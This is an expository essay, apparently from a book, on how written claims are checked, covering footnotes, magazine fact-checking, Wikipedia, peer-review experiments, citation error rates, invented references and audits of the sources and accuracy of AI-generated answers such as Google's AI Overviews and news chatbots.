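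A footnote gives readers a source they can trace, and it makes lying riskier because a hostile reader may check that source. Yet Grafton doubts that notes can prove everything in the text. Historians choose which documents to cite, and few readers follow the references. Notes also persuade even people who don't read them, by showing that the author has spent time on the research.

Other scholars were best able to use footnotes. Checking one of Ranke's could require knowing several languages and getting permission to enter a foreign archive. Such notes also favour people who left documents. A historian could cite an ambassador's dispatch much more easily than the memories of the ambassador's cook.

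### Magazine fact-checkers

American magazines went further and paid people to repeat some of the writer's work. *Time*, founded in 1923, employed researchers to verify its articles. *The New Yorker* started fact-checking after a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay contained so many errors that her mother protested. A checker there typically gets the writer's notes and sources, goes through the article word by word, and phones people to ask whether they said or did what the article describes.

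In *Checkpoints* (2009), John McPhee describes how far one fact-checker went to confirm a story. A physicist had told McPhee that a Japanese balloon bomb disrupted a reactor making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The checker, Sara Lippincott, spent a long time looking for someone to confirm it, and McPhee was ready to cut the passage. Shortly before the magazine went to press, Lippincott reached a former manager of the site, and the story stayed in.

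Unlike most referees, such a checker goes back to the evidence, or at least to the people who have it. *Time* and *Newsweek* gave this job almost entirely to women and rarely let them write, leaving that to men. In 1970, 46 women at *Newsweek* filed a discrimination complaint.

Fact-checkers are weakest against a writer who invents the sources as well as the story. Stephen Glass of *The New Republic* had worked as a fact-checker himself and knew what checkers wanted to see, so he forged notes and created a website for a company that did not exist. The magazine's checkers missed the fraud. In 1998, a reporter at another publication looked for the company instead of relying on Glass's notes, and could not find it. The magazine then concluded that Glass had made up all or part of 27 articles.

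### Encyclopedias from signatures to sources

An encyclopedia article usually summarises a subject for people who will not read the sources. Traditionally, its main safeguard was the author. Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, which began to appear in 1751, marked many articles with a letter that identified the contributor. The eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (1910–11) put initials at the end of its longer articles and listed the contributors' names and posts. Readers could see who had written an article and why that person might know the subject. The *Britannica*'s editors mostly invited established scholars, and fewer than 40 of its roughly 1,500 contributors were women.

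Wikipedia, which started in 2001, lets almost anyone edit and does not require credentials. Editors can also claim credentials they don't have. In 2007 a prominent volunteer who had described himself as a professor of theology turned out to be a 24-year-old without a degree. The site relies on a policy called verifiability rather than on expertise. Under this policy, readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable published source, and editors must cite a source for any quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Whoever wants to keep a claim must show that it meets this standard. A separate rule forbids editors from publishing their own research on the site.

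For years Wikipedia's policy described its standard as "verifiability, not truth". Wikipedia relies on the source for the truth of a claim, a position similar to the Royal Society's in 1752, when it left the truth of a paper to the author. An accurate summary of a mistaken book can therefore meet the rule, and an eyewitness who knows that the book is wrong can't correct the article from memory.

Most checking on Wikipedia happens after publication, so it depends on someone noticing an error. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had once been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim was false and had no source, but it stayed up for about four months on a page that few people read. Wikipedia's records are far more complete than the Royal Society's. The site keeps nearly every version of every article and the editors' arguments,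 and anyone can read them.

Those records also show who gets left out. In May 2018 a Wikipedia volunteer turned down a draft article about the physicist Donna Strickland because its references did not show that she was notable enough. The site's rules require substantial coverage by independent sources, and few journalists had written about her. Strickland won a Nobel Prize that October and had a Wikipedia article the same day.

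## Experiments and error counts on peer review and scholarly citation

To find out how many errors referees miss, experimenters have planted some in manuscripts and counted how many of them the referees reported.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran on 607 of its own reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers received the journal's usual guidance and knew that the papers were part of a study.

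Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that peer reviewers found, on average, 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of dividing participants between the groups in a trial, but fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

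These results put d at about 0.3 in the formula e(1 − kd), which gives the error rate that remains after checking. A referee who reads everything would then reduce a 10% error rate only to 7%, and a second, independent referee could reduce it to about 5%.

Some reviewers attended a one-day training workshop and others worked through a training package at home. Both groups found about three major errors in the next paper they reviewed, compared with 2.1 for untrained reviewers. Six months later, there was no longer a clear difference. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

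The 30% figure may be too low, because a reviewer who has found enough errors to recommend rejection has little reason to look for more. The *BMJ*'s then editor reported that none of 300 reviewers found more than five of the eight errors planted in an earlier test. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, was one of the 300. She later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had told the journal the paper was probably unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely, but nobody took up the offer. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped early.

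However, a careful reader could find all the planted errors in the text. Referees are much less likely to detect invented data. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* gives the example of Hwang Woo-Suk, whose two fraudulent papers on stem cells appeared in *Science*.

### Two committees for the same paper

Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how much the decision to publish a paper depends on who makes it. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated it without telling the committees, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

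| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Expected disagreement if both chose at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have been different if the conference had repeated its review. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 2021 disagreement rate counts these as agreements. Without them, the rate is 27%. But many of the disputed papers were borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the rate to 16%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists.

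Cortes and Lawrence explain the 2014 disagreement with a simple model of the score that reviewer j gives to paper i:

yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, bⱼ is how generous the reviewer generally is, and εᵢⱼ is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After removing the effect of generosity, they estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion. So about half the remaining variation in scores came from views that other reviewers did not share.

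Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations. Among the accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention more than accuracy, though, and agreement between the committees would not have proved them right either, since two committees that both chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly.

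None of this shows directly whether peer review makes published research more accurate. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* reports that a 2003 Cochrane review found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, and adds that there are few randomised studies. A direct test would require a journal to publish some randomly chosen manuscripts unreviewed, which few editors would want to do. The Cochrane finding therefore mainly reflects a lack of evidence and does not show that peer review has no effect.

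### What rejection and deterrence add

A referee who misses most of a paper's errors can still stop the paper. Suppose a referee has a 30% chance of catching each major error, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of m errors is

1 − 0.7ᵐ

which is 96% for a paper with nine major errors but only 30% for a paper with one. Referees should therefore be much better at stopping bad papers than at removing the last mistake from a good one. The *BMJ* trial fits this pattern. Among reviewers who went on to review at least one more paper, 70% recommended rejecting the first, although on average they had found under a third of its major errors. The second NeurIPS committee sometimes acted as a backstop as well. In 2021 the organisers turned down four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw.

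Rejected papers can still circulate. Cortes and Lawrence could trace 680 of them because the authors had released them elsewhere. But a reader who knows which outlets are selective can still use the reviewers' decision, as can a guideline panel or a search engine.

Review may also improve papers that no referee criticises. Researchers who expect specialists to read their methods have a reason to fix mistakes before submitting, or not to submit a weak paper. Planted-error experiments can't measure this effect, because the experimenters added the errors to finished papers. An AI system that retrieves journal articles benefits both from this deterrence and from referees' selection of papers.

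### How often scholars misstate what they cite

After publication, a claim reaches most people through other writers' citations, which referees seldom check against the sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that did check citations against their sources, covering about 32,000 citations, mostly in journal articles. In 16.9% of cases, the article misstated its source or cited it for something the source had taken from elsewhere. In 8.0% of cases, the error was major, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all.

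One author cited a source for a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the source never mentioned the condition. In a typical minor error, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients. The 2026 review for pediatricians gave the wrong figure for LEAP's risk reduction, which would also count as minor.

Error rates vary widely between the pooled studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier version of their analysis, put the total error rate at 25.4%. That figure was inflated because many studies had counted references rather than each use of a reference. Correcting for this brings the older studies down to 17.0%, so the lower pooled rate is not evidence that authors have become more careful.

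If 8% of citations contain a major error, meaning that the source does not support the claim, then by Hooper's rule a claim passed through five citations in a row would have a 66% chance of avoiding a major error (0.92⁵).

### Claims that outgrow their evidence

Citation errors do more damage when they all favour the same conclusion. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the claim that β-amyloid damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. β-amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

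Four papers, all from a single laboratory, reported data supporting the claim. Six papers, two of them from the same laboratory, reported data that weakened or contradicted it. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the supporting four. Most of the rest of the literature added no evidence. Of all the chains of citations from one paper to the next in the network, 95% ran through four review articles by one research group. At least 200 journal articles presented the claim as likely or established, so a reader who counted them would have seen overwhelming agreement, nearly all of it dependent on one laboratory.

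Some authors also misreported what their sources had found. One study had found no β-amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supporting citation paths. Other authors presented a guess as fact. An early paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it when stating without qualification that the deposits come first.

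Greenberg chose this claim because it matters to patients, so the study can't show how common such distortions are. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern among surgeons who removed bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. They mostly cited one another, while an article that questioned the operation received two citations.

A single missing qualification can mislead. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter about 39,946 hospital patients. Roughly a third of them had received opioid painkillers, and the letter reported a low rate of addiction, as Becker, a doctor at Yale, recounts in the *BMJ*. It did not cover people who take opioids at home for months. By March 2017 other authors had cited the letter 608 times. In an analysis the journal published that year, 72% of the citations used the letter as evidence that addiction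 was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. One author wrote that a group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction", according to CBS News.

The letter was real and signed, and anyone with access to the journal could have read it in a minute. But few of the writers who cited it mentioned its limits, so being able to trace the source did not protect readers. The journal did not attach a warning to the letter until 37 years after publication. We can't tell from the count how much the citations changed what doctors prescribed.

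Formal corrections often fail to reach later writers too. A journal can retract a paper it finds to be fraudulent or badly wrong, declaring that nobody should rely on it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers*, collected 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Although some writers had probably finished their articles before the notice appeared, and some may have cited a part of the paper that was still sound, the retractions made little difference to how people wrote about the papers.

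### AI in the referee's chair

Many referees now use AI to write their reports. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a program to tell human reviews from AI-generated ones. It classed almost none of the 2022 reviews as AI-generated, but for 2025 it classed 20% as AI-generated at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*. The program was trained on output from a single AI model, so it may have missed text from others, and it was not designed to detect light editing. Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, found that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference in full and had played some part in more than half.

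AI reviews may also be more lenient. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study of ICLR reviews, at least 15.8% of which showed signs of AI help. These reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers did and slightly raised the papers' chances of acceptance.

It is harder to establish whether AI finds more errors than people do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after models had caught an easier set almost at once. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, including 22 that GPT-5.5 missed. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

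The 71% does not show that AI beats the *BMJ*'s reviewers, because no human reviewed Litvak's papers and the fields and errors were different. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an editor would have to sort through about 50 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Other systems have done much worse on other errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several systems, which used a much smaller model, caught 27% of logical errors planted in 115 papers. Some errors appeared in that system's working notes but not in its final review, much as Greenhalgh's unlisted objections never reached the *BMJ*.

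AI can instead help human referees write better reports. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a randomised experiment at ICLR in which a language model offered optional feedback on 20,000 reviews. The 27% of reviewers who revised their reviews made them about 80 words longer. Longer reviews may be more useful to authors, but length doesn't show that the reviewers found more errors. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society nevertheless plan to add assessments by Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process. Refine.ink caught 57 of Litvak's 100 errors.

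### References to papers that do not exist

Language models can invent references, and authors who don't check them pass them on to journals. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 to works that did not exist, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The rate rose from about one paper in 2,828 containing such a reference in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team could not determine the causes, which may include businesses that sell fraudulent papers as well as careless use of AI.

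Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 111 million references in four archives for titles that matched nothing in several large databases. Some real works also fail to match, so they took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted any later increase as invented references. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, an archive of social science drafts. They estimate that the four archives gained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

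The two audits of PubMed Central produced very different rates. Topaz's team found one invented reference in about 24,000 over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 by August 2025. Part of the gap comes from the dates, since invented references were becoming more common. Another likely reason, according to Practical Neurology, is that Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier. Invented papers often have no identifier, so the audit probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues avoid that problem but can't identify which individual references are false.

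Checks before publication remove few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint archive, don't systematically check references, but the submissions they reject have 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in those they accept. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of all invented references get past moderation.

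Invented references are still far rarer than misused real ones. Their rate of 0.27% is about a thirtieth of the rate of major misquotations in medicine. They are also easier to catch, because software can look up every title before a paper goes to referees, but somebody has to read the source to notice a misquotation. Almost nobody removes invented references after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged were still uncorrected.

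## Audits of the sources and claims in AI answers

Auditors have begun to check the citations in AI answers, as researchers have done for medical journals, where about 8% of citations contain a major error. Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews found that 11% and about 43% of claims were unsupported. The rates differ partly because the auditors asked different questions and partly because they defined support differently.

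### How an audit works

An auditor sends a list of questions to an AI system and saves each answer and the pages it links to. The auditor splits each answer into claims and compares each claim with the page cited for it. A claim counts as supported if the page states or implies it. Many auditors also rate the cited sites for reliability. A large audit involves too many pages for people to read, so another AI model usually makes the comparisons, and people check a sample of its results.

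Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe a parent who asked Google whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. The auditors' software found no such instruction on any of the cited pages, and human coders agreed. Many doctors now consider this old advice unnecessary if a child seems well, but the auditors were checking only whether the cited pages supported it, so it would have been unsupported even if every doctor still gave it.

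A supported claim can be false, and an unsupported one can be true:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | Eight million people in Taiwan signed a petition to impeach the president |
| Unsupported | The right temperature, next to a link to a weather page that has since changed | Francis was still pope in late May 2025 |

The example of the Taiwanese petition comes from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Microsoft's Copilot made the false claim and linked to an article that did report eight million signatures. The article was on one of 13 fake news sites that the French government had identified as a network. The claim about the pope comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. A month after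 Pope Francis died, a journalist at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT answered incorrectly, and one of the links in its answer led to a Wikipedia article about Yle.

An auditor who checks only for support would pass the claim about the petition and fail the one about the temperature. To find false claims, the auditor needs another source of truth, such as an answer key or a panel of doctors.

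### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues took their 55,393 queries from Google's daily lists of trending searches in the United States. Slightly more than half of the queries were about sports. The queries produced 7,583 overviews, typically with eight links. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. It gave one of five verdicts on each of 98,020 claims.

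| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three make up the 11.0% that the auditors count as unsupported. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited coverage, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7% most of the claims were unsupported.

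The true rate of failure may be well below 11%. Many of the claims that failed were temperatures and forecasts. Google had taken these correctly from live data, but the cited pages no longer showed them when the auditors' software read the pages. The software also skipped social media and video pages because it could not read them reliably. Slightly more than half of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, which is unlikely, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

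However, the software left some claims untested. Its instructions were to extract facts and leave out advice, so it would probably have ignored "keep the child awake". In a sample of 100 overviews, it also missed about 17% of the facts that human readers found. Its verdicts on the claims it did extract were good. When two people rechecked 100 of these verdicts, they disagreed with only two, both of which were too generous.

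When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in 0.06% of cases and the set of linked pages was identical in 0.24%. Some of this variation is reasonable because news changes from day to day. But the variation also makes errors harder to correct, because the next person who asks the same thing will probably get different sentences with different links.

### Health questions

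Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI systems. For each conversation, physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. Over three days in September 2026, Google produced overviews for 96.4% of the questions. Google's policy of withholding overviews on some sensitive subjects evidently does not apply to most medical questions of this kind.

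The auditors counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. Of 24,060 statements, about half linked to pages that the software could evaluate. Another 20.8% made factual claims without a link. The rest were mostly headings and conversational phrases, or linked to pages that the software could not open.

A program called HallOumi judged 47.1% of the checkable statements to be supported. It was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1% of those that human coders thought were supported, and rejected 90.9% of those they thought were not. If p is the share that people would call supported, HallOumi should accept

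0.761p + (1 − 0.909)(1 − p)

The first term covers the supported statements that it recognises, and the second covers the unsupported ones that it lets through. Setting this equal to 0.471 gives

p = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

or 56.7%. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Overviews had no links anywhere for 6.4% of low-risk questions, 8.1% of medium-risk questions and 17.6% of high-risk questions. The auditors classed emergencies, for example, as high risk because a poor answer could delay urgent care. Question length explains part of the difference, since some HealthBench questions are much longer than a normal search. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the rates still rose with risk, but by much less (4.3%, 6.5% and 7.5%).

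### Why the two rates differ

The difference in support between the two audits may not be due to medicine being harder than sports. Health had the highest support of any topic in the audit of trending searches, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Difficulty also explains little within the health audit, where uncorrected support was 52.2% for questions that needed little clinical knowledge and 46.3% for those that needed the most. For the shorter questions it was 49.9%.

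The rules for counting probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages linked to the claim itself. A claim about concussion that links to a Mayo Clinic page, but is supported only by a Cleveland Clinic page cited two paragraphs later, would pass the first test and fail the second.

The audits also divided the text differently. Xu and colleagues tested one fact at a time, while HallOumi checked whole sentences and passed a statement if at least half of its factual sentences were supported. A sentence with several facts can fail on any of them. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all three facts in a sentence are supported is only 70% (0.89³). The audits also treated advice differently. Health answers contain a lot of it,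 and the audit of trending searches left it out.

A third result suggests that the share of supported statements also depends on the questions asked. Agnoli and colleagues cite an evaluation by Oumi, the company that developed HallOumi. The evaluation, which the *New York Times* featured in April 2026, used the same program and found that 67% of statements in AI Overviews were supported, about 20 percentage points more than the uncorrected figure for HealthBench questions. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams applied the program.

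For a parent with a medical question, the lower rate of support is probably the better guide. The questions behind it are closer to what a parent would ask, and a parent who doubts a sentence will most likely open the link beside it. Few people would read all eight pages to look for the missing fact.

### Which pages the systems cite

A claim can match its source and still be wrong if the source is unreliable. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using a measure that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other results on the first page of the search. Almost 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page, and links to these sites had slightly higher scores than the rest.

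Much of the overviews' advantage comes from the unvetted posts and videos on the first page, which made up 41% of the ordinary results but only 14% of the pages that overviews cited. The advantage reverses when overviews are compared with only the top one, three or five results, which people are most likely to read. It also disappears with a reliability measure based on how news sites link to one another. The main measure covers only about 60% of the links in overviews and half of the ordinary results, and it rates whole sites, so a careless article on a good site gets the site's score.

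The health audit compared the pages cited by overviews with the top five search results and found a small disadvantage for the overviews. Overviews cited fewer than half of those five pages. They linked relatively more often to commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less often to the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. The auditors scored every page on six items from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether it gives an author's credentials, lists its references, shows a date and discloses who paid for it. The ordinary results did better on four of the six. Their largest advantage, about a fifth of a standard deviation, was in whether a page had a qualified author or reviewer or came from a recognised institution.

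The two audits therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. An overview's sources are better than a typical first-page result and probably a little worse than the top few. A reader who would have scrolled down to a forum thread gets better sources from the overview, though one who would have opened the first result may get slightly worse ones.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written alternative to Wikipedia, in October 2025. *What did Elon change?* (2025), by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, compared nearly all of it with Wikipedia. Much of the text was close to Wikipedia's, but Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have banned, including dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. Wikipedia's own ratings favour Wikipedia, but ratings by outside scholars gave a similar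 result. The comparison shows that an AI system can reuse Wikipedia's text without adopting its standards for sources. It does not show how many of Grokipedia's claims are false, since an article about neo-Nazis might reasonably cite a neo-Nazi forum to show what its members believe.

### What good sources and supported claims predict

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether those sources supported its claims. That makes sense if most errors arise when the system composes its summary, because a better page does not stop the system from adding something that isn't on it. This independence also limits how far better sources can improve accuracy. Suppose a cited page is right 95% of the time and the system restates it correctly 89% of the time. By Hooper's rule, about 85% of claims reach the reader intact. Replacing the page with one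 that is right 99% of the time raises this only to 88%.

People also hope that supported answers are more often right. To test this, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against the physicians' list for that question. On a sample of other answers, GPT-4.1 had agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. They advised getting care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency cases.

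Outright errors were less common than missing information, but some were serious. On a general check, 93.4% of overviews contained no factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific false or dangerous claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. One such claim was that checking blood levels every two weeks is enough for a drug that can become toxic within days.

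The share of supported statements in an overview had almost no correlation (0.01) with its combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no links scored 40.4%, about the same as those with links (39.2%). The auditors offer three possible explanations: the web pages may be out of date or disagree with the physicians, the model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

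This result does not prove that a supported sentence is no more likely to be true than an unsupported one. The correlation compares whole overviews, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. An overview can have a source for every sentence and still omit something the doctor wanted included. Both measurements also contain errors, and random errors tend to hide a weak relationship. Among the shorter questions, the correlation was still only 0.06. A better test would compare doctors' judgments of individual supported and unsupported sentences.

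Links are therefore a poor sign that a health answer is accurate or complete, though they are still useful to readers who open them. The parent whose child had bumped their head could have discovered that the cited pages contained no advice about keeping the child awake, and might have found the advice they did contain.

### News answers in 2025

News is a harder test in one respect, because an answer that was right last month may be wrong today. For the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. They judged 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

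The problems with sources included links to pages that did not contain the claim, links to pages that did not exist, and missing links. Yle's team called some of the links "ceremonial citations", references that give an impression of research without backing up the claims. Copilot answered a British question about bird flu by reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Checking only whether the source supported the claim would probably not have caught this problem, since the article presumably did report a trial.

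Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant faults in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the others. The journalists' wording may have contributed, since they began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name without linking to anything it had published. Few ordinary users would ask for a particular broadcaster's material. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers for readers, although the examples in the report leave little doubt that many of the errors were real.

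The figures describe the systems of that time. In a similar BBC study of answers from December 2024, the BBC's own journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% six months later. They had used paid or business versions of several assistants in the earlier round, so the improvement may have been somewhat larger than the figures suggest.

Other tests from 2025 produced similarly poor results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, from Columbia Journalism Review, reports a test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked each tool to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, although the researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace. The test measured whether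 the tools could find a known source, so it doesn't show how often they answer ordinary questions incorrectly.

NewsGuard's August 2025 audit found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in about a third of their answers (reported in Euronews, 2025). This may be partly because chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The EBU report notes that they gave no response to 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 but responded to every question a year later.

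### Propaganda and elections in 2026

A year later, chatbots did much better in a test that compared them with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR, the American public radio network, prepared with NewsGuard researchers. Each was based on a false story, promoted by China, Iran or Russia, that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. One asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot noticed the false premise.

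NPR put questions to six chatbots and four search engines to test how well they spot foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked the false story they were asked about roughly three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%). The search engines failed to challenge it on 18 of 120 results pages (15%).

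NPR judged the search engines leniently. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it gave false information, so a page with one good article and several bad ones would pass. A hurried reader could easily open one of the bad ones, so the chatbots' real advantage may be larger than NPR found. But the test had only 30 questions, and a few very hard ones could account for many of the failures on both sides.

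The AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the false stories but did worse than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still included useful context and links. But rare questions are a fair test of how the summaries handle propaganda, because few reliable pages contradict a false story when it is new.

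Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, was impressed by the chatbots. He told NPR that he often starts with a chatbot or Google's AI Mode when researching an unfamiliar subject, partly because these tools can find corrections in other languages. Someone who reads only English would probably never see a Ukrainian fact-check in ordinary search results.

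A chatbot can also get the source of a claim wrong. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video made to look like the magazine's work. A reader who trusts *Le Point* would have had good reason to believe it, and the magazine could have taken the blame.

NPR's results also do not apply to every chatbot or subject. In an August 2026 audit by NewsGuard, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek in Mandarin about the Taiwanese petition, it repeated the false claim and cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

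The worst audit result is for answers about elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. An answer could fail because of its sources or its slant even if every statement in it was correct, so the 90% is not the share of answers that were false. Judgements of slant are also easier to dispute than a wrong date. Because the figure combines all three faults, a voter can't use it to work out how often an answer about, say, a polling place would be wrong.

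Human fact-checkers may deserve some of the credit for the chatbots' success against propaganda. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues on false stories that had received little reliable coverage. AI models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had examined, but only 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their work may not explain the whole difference. But if it explains some of the difference, a chatbot's ability to reject a false story depends partly on someone having investigated that story and published the result.

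## Tests of what changes when a model restates expert work

Auditors of live AI answers can see when a claim does not match the cited page, but they seldom know which text the system used. In a controlled test, researchers give a model a text they have chosen and compare its output with the original.

### Summaries that claim too much

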